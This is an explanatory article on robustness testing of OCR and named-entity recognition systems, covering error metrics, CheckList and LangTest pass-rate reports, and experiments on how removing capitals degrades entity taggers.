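# Robustness testing of OCR and named-entity systems with typos, casing changes, noise and many languages

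## Reading text, finding names and measuring errors

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters that a computer can search and process. Named-entity recognition (NER) marks the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in text and labels each with its type. Libraries run OCR and then NER to index old newspapers, and companies do the same to extract names and amounts from invoices. Developers usually score both on clean input, with sharp scans, correct spelling and ordinary capitals. Robustness testing makes controlled changes to the input, such as adding typos, blurring the page or putting the text in capitals, and measures how much worse the output gets. Each change is called a perturbation, and its strength, such as the share of words with a typo or the width of the blur, is called its severity.

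### One invoice line

A scanner turns a paper invoice with the line "Paid to Ines Duarte, 1,850 EUR" into a grid of pixels. A classic OCR program such as Tesseract then works in stages. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (Beyene and Dancy, 2026) lists these as binarisation (making every pixel black or white), segmentation (cutting the page into lines and characters) and character classification. Layout analysis finds the blocks of text and their order.

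The OCR program outputs a string of 30 characters, counting spaces and the comma. The NER program splits the string into words and gives each a tag. In the usual scheme, B marks the first word of an entity, I marks each later word in it, and O marks a word outside any entity. So "Ines" gets B-PER, "Duarte" I-PER, "1,850" B-MONEY and "EUR" I-MONEY, while "Paid" and "to" each get O. An accounting program can then book 1,850 euros to Ines Duarte. A chain of programs like this, each working on the output of the one before, is called a pipeline.

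Errors can enter at every step. *Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Hamdi and colleagues, 2021) lists stains, faint print and ink showing through from the back of the page; low resolution, skew and blur from the scanner; and unfamiliar fonts. Layout analysis can also fail, so that one line of output runs across two columns. On an invoice, that could pair Ines Duarte with somebody else's amount even if every character is correct.

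The effect of an OCR error on later steps depends on which clues it destroys. NER systems rely on capital letters, typical name endings and nearby trigger words. One trigger word that Ehrmann and colleagues mention is "to", which often precedes a person or a place. If OCR reads the capital I in "Ines" as a lowercase L, the result, "lnes", looks almost the same on screen but has lost its capital, so the NER program may miss part or all of the name. If OCR reads 1,850 as 1,350, all the clues remain, so the program labels the amount as usual and the wrong sum goes on to the accounts.

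Many newer systems skip the stages and use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to write out the text of a page. Because the model has learned what text usually looks like, it may correct a typo instead of copying it, an error that Tesseract rarely makes. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) found that such models often return "problem" when the page has the typo "prbolem".

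### Character and word error rates

The character error rate (CER) is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn the output into the true text, divided by the length of the true text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of characters in the true text. OCR-D, a German initiative on OCR for historical prints, gives the example of "ſind" (German for "are", with the old long s) misread as "fmd". Correcting this means replacing f with ſ, inserting an i, and replacing m with n. Three edits over four characters give a CER of 75%. A person would probably see only two mistakes, since ſ looks like f and "in" looks like m.

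The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words in place of characters. If OCR reads the invoice line as "Paid to Ines Duarte, 1,350 EUR", one of the six words and one of the 30 characters are wrong, so the WER is 16.7% and the CER is 3.3%. The choice of unit can change which system looks better, because three wrong characters may be in one word or spread across three. *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (2026) cites an example in which the system with the lower CER (3.24% against 4.67%) had the higher syllable error rate (14.11% against 13.33%).

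Small conventions also affect these numbers. CER can exceed 100%. If the true text is "EUR" and the output is "EUR EUR EUR", the CER is eight edits over three characters, or 267%. OCR-D avoids this by dividing the edits by the sum of edits and correct characters, which gives 8/11, or 73%. Some tools count an accented letter as one character and others as two, depending on how the file encodes it. In *A survey of OCR evaluation tools and metrics*, Neudecker, Baierer and colleagues (2021) ran five evaluation tools over the same historical pages and warn that error rates from different tools are often not directly comparable, so a one-point difference in CER between two publications may not reflect a real difference in accuracy.

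Reading order also affects CER. Scoring tools commonly join all the text on a page into one string before comparing it with the correct text. If the OCR program has run two columns together, the strings no longer line up, and CER is high even when every character is right. Beyene and Dancy write that a model can scramble the columns and still have a perfect CER, but this can only be true where the tool matches each line or block separately. *The Character Error Vector* (2026) offers a way to separate recognition errors from layout errors. Running OCR on text regions that a person has marked shows only the recognition errors, and filling the program's own regions with the true characters shows only the layout errors.

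### A small error rate and a wrong amount

The misread invoice line has a CER of 3.3%, and the payment is off by 500 euros. Reading "Paid" as "Pald" gives the same CER without affecting the payment. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, describes other errors that are as small and as costly, such as a lost minus sign or a figure moved from the debit column to the credit column.

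CER is still useful for judging whole transcriptions. In *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, Nguyen and Zang (2026) asked readers to rate about 180 of them in each of three languages. CER, computed after removing case, spaces and punctuation, tracked the ratings closely, with rank correlations of 0.93 in English, 0.90 in Vietnamese and 0.76 in Chinese. It did as well as the severity-weighted score they had designed, or better. But it does not distinguish individual errors by how much they matter. It counts "strategicallv" for "strategically" the same as "ACFD" for the agency "AGFD", though readers can correct the adverb far more easily than the acronym.

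Scoring systems by facts can rank them differently from scoring by edit distance. For *FinCriticalED*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 9,481 facts on 859 pages of financial documents, then checked which were transcribed correctly. Qwen3.5-397B had a lower edit distance from the true text than Llama-4-Maverick (2.59% against 3.70%) but got fewer facts right (89.70% against 96.92%). Removing punctuation before scoring, a common step, makes edit distance even worse at detecting factual errors. *FinCriticalED* gives "16,950" and "16.950" as an example of a tiny change that makes a figure false, and without punctuation the two strings are identical.

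### Precision, recall and F1

NER needs other measures, because a program can go wrong by marking too much or too little. Precision is the share of marked entities that are right. Recall is the share of true entities that the program finds. Say an invoice contains ten entities, and the program marks eight stretches of text, six of them correctly. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

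F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 66.7%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a program marks only one of ten entities, and marks it correctly, its precision is 100%, its recall is 10% and its F1 is 18%.

Error counts also depend on the definition of a correct answer. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, describes a competition whose data NER developers still use. Its scoring accepts only exact matches, so marking "Ines" where the truth is "Ines Duarte" counts as two errors, a wrong entity and a missed one. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Named Entity Recognition*, by Li, Sun and colleagues (2018), describes an older, looser rule that gives credit for the right type as long as the marked text overlaps the true entity. A typo that makes a system miss one word in many names will look far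 more damaging under exact matching.

Under either rule, a scorer that compares only positions and labels misses the wrong amount. In "Paid to Ines Duarte, 1,350 EUR", the program has marked a person and a sum of money in the right places with the right labels, so its F1 is 100%.

### Three ways to judge a perturbed item

Most robustness tests run each item through the system twice, once clean and once perturbed. If a system gets 90 of 100 invoice lines right on clean scans and 88 on blurred ones, two lines may have gone wrong, or seven may have gone wrong while five became right. Each such change is called an answer flip, and counting flips requires a paired test because the two averages show only the net change.

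The tester can judge the perturbed output against the true answer, which measures correctness. The tester can also compare it with the system's own output on the clean item, which measures consistency. Or the tester can pick a fact, such as "the amount is 1,850", and check whether it is there. The verdicts need not agree, as three imaginary results for a blurred scan of the invoice line show:

| Output, clean scan | Output, blurred scan | Blurred output against the truth | Against the clean output | Amount is 1,850 |
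| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines Duarte, 1,350 | Ines Duarte, 1,350 | wrong | consistent | fails |
| Ines Duarte, 1,850 | Ines Duarle, 1,850 | wrong | inconsistent | passes |
| Ines Duarte, 1,350 | Ines Duarte, 1,850 | right | inconsistent | passes |

The top row is a system that is perfectly consistent and wrong both times. A consistency test would give it full marks.

Consistency is useful because testers can measure it without knowing the correct answers. Neudecker and colleagues note that libraries digitise millions of pages and can transcribe very few by hand. Some testers use another system's output in place of human transcriptions. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) had no human transcription for most of its 315 pages and used the output of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the reference. Scores against that reference measure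 agreement between two systems. The paper warns that using Gemini's output could favour systems that tidy up text in the same way.

Before judging anything, the tester also has to decide whether the perturbation changes the right answer. Blur doesn't. A typo on the page does, if the job is to transcribe, because the correct transcription now contains the typo. Lee and colleagues built their test on this. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean, rendered the results as crisp page images, and took the altered text as the truth. A model that returns "problem" both for "problem" and for "prbolem" is consistent, and on the altered page it is wrong. (For a search index the repair might be welcome. For a court record it would not be.)

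Their paired results also show that models with the same error rate on clean pages can differ when some words are scrambled. On clean English pages, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B each got 0.35% of words wrong. On pages where about 7% of the words had scrambled letters, Gemini-3-Flash got 0.41% of the unscrambled words wrong, and Qwen3.5-4B got 2.18% wrong.

Lee and colleagues compared error rates only on documents that a model had processed in every version without a refusal or an endless repetition, so that each comparison covered the same pages. For the small model Gemma4-E2B, this left 255 of the 500 Chinese documents. Its reported loss therefore excludes the other 245, where it failed outright at least once.

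### Random, modelled and searched-for perturbations

Random noise is the easiest kind to make, and its severity is simple to set. Lee and colleagues, for example, turned "standard" into "xkpmewqi" by drawing letters at random. But no typist or scanner produces such words, and testing with them alone can miss a model's tendency to correct altered words instead of reading them as written. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read out one highlighted word, it never restored the original of a randomly altered word, but it did so for 4.9% of words with scrambled letters ("sdanartd") and 6.0% of words with lookalike letters ("stsndord").

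Modelled noise imitates errors that really occur. A tester might count how often an OCR program reads 8 as 3, or "in" as m, and then insert those mistakes at the same rates. The lookalike letters only partly do this, because they come from a list of similar shapes rather than from counted errors. However, a noise model only fits the systems it was built from. He and colleagues found that the specialised reader DeepSeek-OCR made fixed, repetitive mistakes, which a table of letter confusions can reproduce. GPT-4o sometimes finished a sentence with text from elsewhere that began the same way, which such a table cannot reproduce. Nguyen and Zang report a similar difference for single letters. The classic program EasyOCR reads "by" as "bv", while a vision-language model writes "has" for "had", which a spelling check doesn't catch.

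Searched-for perturbations are edits that a tester or a program tries one after another until the system fails. Suppose an NER program fails to recognize "Ines Duarte" after 2 of 100 possible one-letter changes. Random typos will then show a failure rate of 2% for this name, while a search through all 100 changes will find a failure every time. The 2% rate measures how often accidental typos hide the name, and the search shows whether someone could hide it deliberately. Using the search result to predict everyday errors would overstate the problem by a factor of fifty.

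### Averaging over items or over groups

A system's overall score depends on whether results are averaged over items or over groups of items. Suppose a system reads 81 of 90 lines in Latin script correctly (90%) and 2 of 10 lines in Telugu script (20%). It scores 83% averaged over lines but 55% averaged over scripts. For entity types, Li and colleagues call these micro- and macro-averaging, and they note that large classes can dominate the micro-average. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) averages over documents, so a short letter counts as much as a long book.

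The separate figures are still needed alongside either average. In the test by He and colleagues, the OCR program MinerU2.5 got 94.64% of all facts right but only 54.05% of the currency signs and units. Because of gaps like this, some testers set a minimum pass rate for each group.

The mean can also be far from the error rate of a typical page. If nine pages have a CER of 2% and a tenth reaches 500% because the system repeated itself, the mean is 51.8% and the median is 2%. Capping each page at 100% lowers the mean to 11.8%. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* reports the mean, the median and the capped mean, along with the share of pages with obvious failures, such as empty or looping output.

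## Test suites with minimum pass rates, from CheckList to LangTest

A system can score well on average and still fail almost every sentence of one particular kind. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for finding such failures. It is adapted from software engineering, where testers check one behaviour at a time without looking at the code. The tester starts with a grid in which each row is a skill, such as vocabulary, negation, tolerance of typos or the handling of names, and each column is a type of test. The tester then fills in as many cells as make sense for the task. The paper won the best-paper award at ACL 2020, a leading conference on language processing.

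### The CheckList grid

One of CheckList's three types of test, the minimum functionality test, is a set of short, easy sentences with known answers. Testers usually write a template and let the computer fill it in. The template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" produces "I didn't love the food", "I can't say I like the service" and every other combination, so ten entries for each slot give 1,000 sentences.

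An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect the tester can predict. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make a system rate the tweet as more positive. Both tests compare the system's output with its output on the original text, so testers can run them on any text they have.

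Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. In November 2019 they tested the paid services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In the invariance tests, a case failed only if the label changed and the system's probability moved by more than 0.1, so small wobbles did not count. These are some of the failure rates:

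| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

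The researchers published the tests with high failure rates, so the table shows that these faults exist but not how often a customer would run into them.

The method also found gaps that an ordinary test set had missed. BERT, a research language model trained for the same task on film reviews, was right on 91.5% of the review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of template sentences with the negation at the end, like the one about the plane. Presumably a model can ignore the "not" in many of the film reviews and still get the answer right.

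In the row of the grid labeled "NER", Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether systems built for other tasks handle names sensibly, not how well NER programs work. For instance, they took pairs of duplicate questions and changed a person's name in one question, so that the two no longer matched. BERT still classified 35.1% of the altered pairs as duplicates, although it had exceeded human accuracy on the standard benchmark for detecting duplicate questions.

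The researchers then asked whether other people could find bugs this way. The Microsoft team behind the sentiment service already had its own test sets, including one for negation, and had been fixing bugs from customers for years. In a session of about five hours it came up with roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate trial, 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours each to test a model for duplicate questions. Those without help found 2.2 serious bugs on average. Those who got the list of skills found 5.5, and those who also got the template tools found 6.2. Most of the gain came from the list, then, although the templates raised the number of cases per test from about 5 to 198. (The participants rated the seriousness of the bugs themselves, but a person who had written none of the tests gave nearly the same ratings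 overall.)

The three commercial services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

CheckList reports failure rates, and the user decides which are too high. In the two-hour trial, participants graded each failure on a scale from "not a bug" to a bug that no model in production should have. LangTest replaces that judgement with a minimum pass rate set in advance.

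### From a customer's bug to generated test cases

LangTest is a free software library from John Snow Labs, a company that makes language software for health care. Martial (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, traces it to a customer's complaint about a model that removed patients' names from medical records. The model caught nearly all names like "Mike Jones" but only about 90% of Asian names like "Wei Wu". The company fixed this with more training examples, then wanted a check it could rerun on every new version of a model. It released one as nlptest, later renamed LangTest. The package page for version 2.8.0, Pacific AI's *LangTest*, advertises more than 60 types of test and lists CheckList first among the research it builds on.

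To test an NER model, the user gives the library a model and a file of sentences. Martial used a shortened version of the CoNLL-2003 test set. The library then works in three steps: it generates altered sentences, runs the model on them and prints a report. John Snow Labs' *Building Responsible Language Models with the LangTest Library* shows what the first step makes of "I live in Berlin.":

| Change | Generated sentence |
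| --- | --- |
| Full stop removed | I live in Berlin |
| Capitals removed | i live in berlin. |
| Typo added | I liive in Berlin. |
| Hashtag added | I live in Berlin. #citylife |

The model should mark Berlin as a location in all four. The typo in this example is in "live" and leaves the name intact. In longer sentences, most random typos will miss the names, so a model can pass many typo cases without being tested on a misspelt name.

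*Beyond Accuracy*, John Snow Labs' walkthrough for medical NER models, uses twelve robustness tests. Three change the casing to uppercase, lowercase or title case (a capital on each word), and two add or strip punctuation. Four others insert slang, insert abbreviations, write numbers as words, or replace adjectives with synonyms. The remaining three imitate OCR misreadings, mishearings by dictation software, and the word substitutions that people with dyslexia tend to make. All twelve edit text, so even the OCR test involves no page image. It inserts typical misreadings into a sentence, and its results depend on how well those resemble the misreadings that a particular OCR program makes.

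Every such test relies on the assumption that the correct labels stay the same after the edit. DaCy's *Robustness and Biases*, documentation for a Danish language toolkit, states this assumption and shows where it starts to fail. With errors in 5% of keystrokes, the sample text is still readable. At 15%, "landshold" ("national team") has become "landshoof", and the developers write that the text tests the limit of what people or models can be expected to understand. A missed name at that error rate may not indicate a flaw in the model.

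John Snow Labs therefore advises users to check the generated cases by hand, and says automation handles 80% of the work. Its example is a fake-news detector. If a test replaces "France" with "Sudan" in "Paris is the Capital of France", the sentence becomes false, and the detector should change its verdict. The company's own article contains a mistake that such a check would catch. It replaces the name in "John Smith is responsible" with four others, and lists the expected sentiment as positive for Wang Li, negative for Darnell Johnson, neutral for Dakota Begay and negative for Juan Moreno. The four cases differ only in the name, so they should all have the same expected sentiment.

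### When an NER case passes

John Snow Labs' *LangTest* documentation defines the expected result of a robustness test as the model's own prediction on the original sentence, which is not necessarily the correct answer. The actual result is the model's prediction on the altered sentence, and the case passes if the two match. John Snow Labs' *For Foundation Models Precision Matters but Stability Matters More* mentions a comparison with the "ground truth", but it also takes the expected result from the original input.

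LangTest's robustness tests measure consistency, so a repeated mistake counts as a pass. A program that never marked any entity would pass every robustness test.

The size of this effect depends on how often the model's output on the original text is wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original sentences right, and 85 of the 100 altered versions pass. Its accuracy on the altered text could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if all ten sentences the model first got wrong pass because the same mistakes recur, and 95% if all ten fail because the new output is correct.

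LangTest also offers accuracy tests, which let a user set a minimum precision, recall or F1 if people have labelled the sentences. These tests score the model on the unaltered text, so they reveal a model that marks no entities, but they don't narrow the range above. To narrow it, the tester also has to score the altered sentences against the labels.

The match also covers everything the model marked in the sentence, so long sentences are harder to pass. Suppose each name has a 95% chance of surviving an edit, independently of the others. A sentence with one name then passes 95% of the time, but one with ten names passes only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The same model could meet a 75% minimum pass rate on short news items and miss it on lists of attendees.

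### The example report, recalculated

For each test, the report lists the number of failed and passed cases, the pass rate, the minimum pass rate and whether the model met it. The table below shows the example report that John Snow Labs published for an NER model, with an added column for the pass rate calculated from the counts.

| Test | Failed | Passed | Printed rate | Rate from the counts | Minimum | Verdict |
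| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punctuation removed | 45 | 252 | 85% | 84.8% | 75% | pass |
| Names replaced by Asian names | 110 | 169 | 65% | 60.6% | 80% | fail |
| Examples per gender | 0 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |
| F1 per gender | 1 | 2 | 67% | 66.7% | 100% | fail |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |

Four of the printed rates agree with their counts, but the rate for replaced names does not. The model passed 169 cases and failed 110, a pass rate of 61%, but the report gives 65%. Either the rate or one of the counts is wrong; 91 failures, for example, would give 65%. The model fails this test either way because both rates are below the 80% minimum, but if the minimum were 63%, it would pass by the printed rate and fail by the counts.

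The pass rates in the column also measure different things. For punctuation, 85% is the share of sentences on which the model's output stayed the same. For F1 per gender, 67% means that the model reached the required F1 for two of the three groups (male, female and unknown), but the summary does not show which group fell short. The row for examples per gender checks the test data rather than the model. It passes if the test file has enough examples of each group, 30 in the article's illustration.

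One more failure would lower the pass rate by a third of a percentage point for punctuation but by 33 points for gender.

### Who picks the minimum

Users set a default minimum pass rate for all tests in a configuration file and can override it for any one test. For robustness and bias tests, the minimums in John Snow Labs' examples range from 50% to 80%. The medical walkthrough sets 70% for all twelve robustness tests. The page on foundation models sets a default of 60% and raises it to 70% for uppercase. In a sample report on John Snow Labs' product page, a model passes 50% of typo cases against a minimum of 65%. In the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of langtest*, an example for a model that answers medical questions sets 50% for uppercase, lowercase, OCR typos and slang.

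A model that passed 60% of its uppercase cases would be acceptable in the last of these examples and unacceptable in the walkthrough. The walkthrough gives no reason for requiring 70%, and the article with the example report gives none for requiring 75% on punctuation and 80% on names. These minimums are best read as placeholders, and a user who copies one adopts a standard that isn't based on the harm a missed name would do.

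A single minimum pass rate also doesn't suit all twelve tests. Removing a full stop leaves every clue to a name in place, so a model that then stops recognizing names in 30% of cases has a strange weakness. The same failure rate after lowercasing would surprise few people who work with NER, because lowercasing removes one of the main clues.

The documentation describes a bar chart that condenses the results further. It shows the percentage of test types that met their minimum pass rate, not the percentage of cases passed. If the minimum is 70% and a model passes 71% of the cases in each of twelve robustness tests, the chart shows 100% for robustness, even though the model failed 29% of the cases.

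### Which name was lost

The walkthrough tries an NER model from spaCy, a widely used language library, on a sentence about Jeff Bezos and Amazon. The model labelled both names correctly in the original sentence. When the sentence was in capitals, it no longer recognised "JEFF BEZOS" as a person or "AMAZON" as an organisation. In lowercase, it missed only "amazon". LangTest would count each altered sentence as one failure, although the model missed two names in capitals and one in lowercase.

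On the invoice line "Paid to Ines Duarte, 1,850 EUR", missing the payee would likewise count the same as missing the amount, or as still marking "Ines Duarte" but now labelling it an organisation. Two models with equal pass rates can therefore make quite different errors, and either could be the better choice for a company that only needs the amounts.

LangTest also produces a detailed report that lists the original sentence, the altered sentence and both outputs for every case, which users can download as a spreadsheet. The summary gives verdicts but does not sort failures by entity type or check whether the output for the original sentence was right, so someone has to do this by hand from the detailed report.

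The walkthrough ends by comparing ner_posology, John Snow Labs' own model for finding drug names and doses, with a rival called med7. The company's model passed all the accuracy tests and beat med7 on most of the robustness tests. John Snow Labs wrote the suite, chose the minimums and sells ner_posology. The example shows how to compare two models with LangTest, but it is weak evidence about which one a hospital should use, particularly because the tests measured robustness as consistency with a model's own output.

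### Retraining on the failures

LangTest can also produce training data from its results. In *LangTest*, a tutorial by John Snow Labs, a function takes the original training set and adds altered copies of its sentences, with the most copies for the tests with the lowest pass rates. If the model did worst on the lowercase test, for example, the new training set will contain many lowercase sentences. The copies keep the original labels, so nobody has to mark the names again. Users can also write their own sentence templates, or have an OpenAI model write more. They then retrain the model and run the suite again.

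Martial did this with a spaCy model trained on CoNLL-2003. Among the tests the model had failed, pass rates rose by 47% and 23% on two robustness tests and by about 5% on the bias tests. Results on the other tests, including accuracy, stayed the same. But an accuracy test only checks whether the score is above its minimum, so with a minimum F1 of 80%, a drop from 90% to 82% would not change the result.

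A higher score after retraining may only mean that the model has learned the suite. John Snow Labs addresses part of this concern by warning users never to retrain on the test cases themselves, because that would inflate the scores. The sentences added for retraining must be new. In Martial's example, they came from the training set and the test cases came from the CoNLL-2003 test set, so the model had not been trained on the test sentences.

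But the same code altered both sets. How much this matters depends on the perturbation. There is only one way to put a sentence in capitals, so a model that has learned to read the library's uppercase sentences should also cope with uppercase text from a user. Typos and OCR errors vary far more. If the library draws its misreadings from a fixed list, a retrained model can learn the list and still fail on the output of a real scanner. To check for this, a tester would have to try the retrained model on errors from another source, such as real OCR output or a type of edit left out of the retraining. Martial and the tutorial reran only the suite that had guided the retraining.

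A short list of familiar tests may miss many of a model's weaknesses. *FLUKE* (2025), a later robustness suite covering several language tasks, found that natural rewordings with the same meaning reduced performance more than traditional edits such as inserting random punctuation. Larger models were more robust only to surface-level changes. A model could therefore improve on typos and punctuation, the kind of edit that LangTest can generate in bulk, and remain just as fragile to rewording.

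Retraining can also raise the pass rate even when the new model finds fewer names, because the expected results come from the model being tested and change with it. Suppose the old model found "Ines Duarte" in the original sentence but missed it in the lowercase version, which counts as a failure. If the new model misses the name in both, the case passes. To rule this out, a tester can keep the human labels for the original sentences, score both models against them on the clean and altered text, and count how many names each model finds.

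## Casing experiments in named-entity recognition

In English, a capital letter in the middle of a sentence often marks a name. Mathews (2025), in *Evaluating Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition through Robustness Testing*, counted capitals in two standard training datasets. In CoNLL-2003, which is mostly news, over 95% of the words in names are capitalised, whatever the type of entity. But many capitalised words are not part of a name. In OntoNotes, a larger and more varied collection, names account for 66.9% of the capitalised words in news, 22.8% in weblogs and 16.2% in telephone conversations.

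An NER program, or tagger, can learn from news text that a capitalised word is probably a name and that a lowercase word almost never is. Only the second rule works well in German, because German writers capitalise every noun, so "Essen" has a capital whether it means the city or food. Lowercasing a text removes the capitals that the first rule relies on and makes the second rule misleading, because every name now looks like an ordinary word.

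*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese and Arabic have no upper and lower case, so casing tests are undefined for them. Software will still run such a test, but converting a Chinese sentence to lowercase returns the same sentence, so a consistency test compares two outputs for identical input. Any deterministic system will pass 100% of the time. If a suite averages that with a 50% pass rate in English, it reports 75%, although the test measured nothing in Chinese.

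### The lowercase test of 2019

Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019) ran the best-known casing experiment in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*. They were concerned with text that lacks reliable capitals, such as informal online writing and the output of speech recognisers and translation programs. Their model, a strong design at the time, was a neural network that reads each sentence in both directions and uses word representations from a language model called ELMo. They trained it on CoNLL-2003 and scored it against the human labels on both the ordinary test set and a lowercase copy.

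When capitals were removed from the text, the named-entity system's F1 fell from 92.45 to 34.46, even though the words, their order and the correct labels stayed the same. The accuracy of a similar network that labels parts of speech fell from 97.85% to 88.66%, so finding names depended far more on capitals than labeling parts of speech did.

The researchers then tried to repair the tagger by changing only the casing of the training or test text. One remedy was to lowercase everything. Another was mixed training, in which the tagger sees sentences both with and without their capitals. The third was truecasing, which means using a second program to restore the capitals. These are the F1 scores:

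| Training text | Treatment of the test text | Original test set | Lowercase test set | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As written | None | 92.45 | 34.46 | 63.46 |
| Lowercase | Lowercased | 89.32 | 89.32 | 89.32 |
| As written, plus a lowercase copy | None | 91.67 | 89.31 | 90.49 |
| Half of the sentences in lowercase | None | 91.68 | 89.05 | 90.37 |
| As written | Truecased | 82.93 | 82.93 | 82.93 |
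| Truecased | Truecased | 90.25 | 90.25 | 90.25 |

Three rows have the same score for both test sets because those methods first lowercase the test text, which makes the two sets identical.

The average of 63.46 in the top row is far from the tagger's score on either test. The tagger is excellent on edited news and close to useless on a lowercase transcript. A tagger that scored about 63 on both tests would be mediocre on both, yet either tagger would meet a required average of 60. The average also gives the two tests equal weight, which is appropriate only if half of all incoming text is in lowercase, and that is true of few real collections.

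A user can estimate performance on other mixtures from the two separate scores. If 10% of the text is in lowercase, the tagger from the top row should score roughly 86.7 overall and the one trained on both versions 91.4. These figures are approximate because the F1 score for a mixture isn't exactly the weighted average of the separate scores. Mixed training lowers the score on ordinary text by 0.78 points, but it gives a higher overall score once more than about 1.4% of the text is in lowercase.

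### Why restoring the capitals did badly

Truecasing the test text, a fix that Mayhew and colleagues call folk wisdom, raised the score on lowercase text by 48 points. But it lowered the score on ordinary text by almost ten points, and it scored well below lowercasing everything.

Mayhew and colleagues trained a truecaser on Wikipedia to read lowercase sentences character by character and predict which letters should be capitals. It restored case with an F1 of 93.01 on Wikipedia but only 77.35 on the CoNLL-2003 test set. Some errors were plain failures, such as leaving the surname in "Mr. susulu" in lowercase. The researchers suspect that much of the drop came from the CoNLL data, which has titles, bylines and sports results in uppercase. A tagger trained on this data learns its unusual casing, which a truecaser trained on Wikipedia doesn't reproduce.

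This also explains the last row of the table. When the training text had gone through the same truecaser, the tagger learned from the kind of casing it would later be given, including the truecaser's errors, and scored 90.25. This method requires running an extra program on every text, and it scores slightly lower than mixed training.

Mixed training preserves correct capitals. The tagger learns names in both forms, so it can use a capital where there is one and rely on the surrounding words elsewhere. The version with half the sentences lowercased has no more training sentences than the original, so extra data can't be the main reason for the gain.

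Two tweets in Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019), *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, show that capitalization can either mislead a tagger or help it. A tagger with ordinary training missed the state in "OHIO IS STUPID I HATE IT", although "Ohio" occurs fifteen times in its training data. A tagger that lowercased all its input found the state but missed the water park "Raging Waters" in the other tweet, where the capitals were the main clue. A tagger trained on a mix of casings found both.

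### Tweets, and an attempt to reproduce the results

Real text is rarely cased as uniformly as a fully lowercased test set, so Mayhew and colleagues also ran their news-trained taggers on 3,580 tweets with capitals of varying quality. They checked only whether a tagger found each name, ignoring the type. Mixed training raised F1 from 58.63 to 66.14. Lowercasing everything, which had worked well on the news sentences, gave the worst score, 53.13, presumably because many tweets have useful capitals.

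Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala (2021), in *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"*, rebuilt the experiments from the published description because they found no public code for the taggers. Mixed training again gave the best average on CoNLL-2003, this time with half of the sentences lowercased (90.19). Truecasing only the test text was again the worst remedy, at 80.89. The order of the other methods changed, with lowercasing everything (89.72) now beating training on full cased and lowercased copies together (89.38), so differences of a point or less between these remedies mean little.

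Two results differed greatly from the original ones. The tagger with ordinary training scored 81.47 on lowercase text, compared with 34.46 in the original. On the tweets, every method scored at least 25 points lower than in the original, and mixed training did not help. The scores were 33.24 without it and 31.31 or 32.94 with it. Kuster and colleagues have no firm explanation for the first difference, but they suspect that an undocumented detail of the original training caused the second.

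Bodapati and colleagues provide better evidence on tweets, having tested three kinds of tagger on a different set. Training on ordinary, lowercase and uppercase copies of the news sentences raised F1 on the tweets by 3.0 to 3.8 points. No score exceeded 34.6, so mixed training probably helps on tweets but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

### Uppercase text and other languages

Bodapati and colleagues also tested uppercase text, which appears in headings and legal documents, and included Spanish, Dutch and German. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) lowercased test sets in English, Czech and German. The table below compares some of the results. All these taggers had ordinary training, and all the English and German scores are for CoNLL-2003.

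| Source | Tagger | Language | Original | Lowercase | Uppercase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayhew and colleagues | Neural, with ELMo | English | 92.45 | 34.46 | not tested |
| Bodapati and colleagues | Neural, with ELMo | English | 92.0 | 34.8 | 71.6 |
| Bodapati and colleagues | Neural, without ELMo | English | 90.8 | 0.4 | 52.3 |
| Kuster and colleagues | Neural, without ELMo | English | 90.63 | 81.47 | not tested |
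| Bodapati and colleagues | Linear, with hand-designed features | English | 89.2 | 57.8 | 75.2 |
| Bodapati and colleagues | Neural, without ELMo | Spanish | 85.4 | 1.0 | 26.8 |
| Bodapati and colleagues | Neural, without ELMo | Dutch | 87.3 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| Bodapati and colleagues | Neural, without ELMo | German | 79.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
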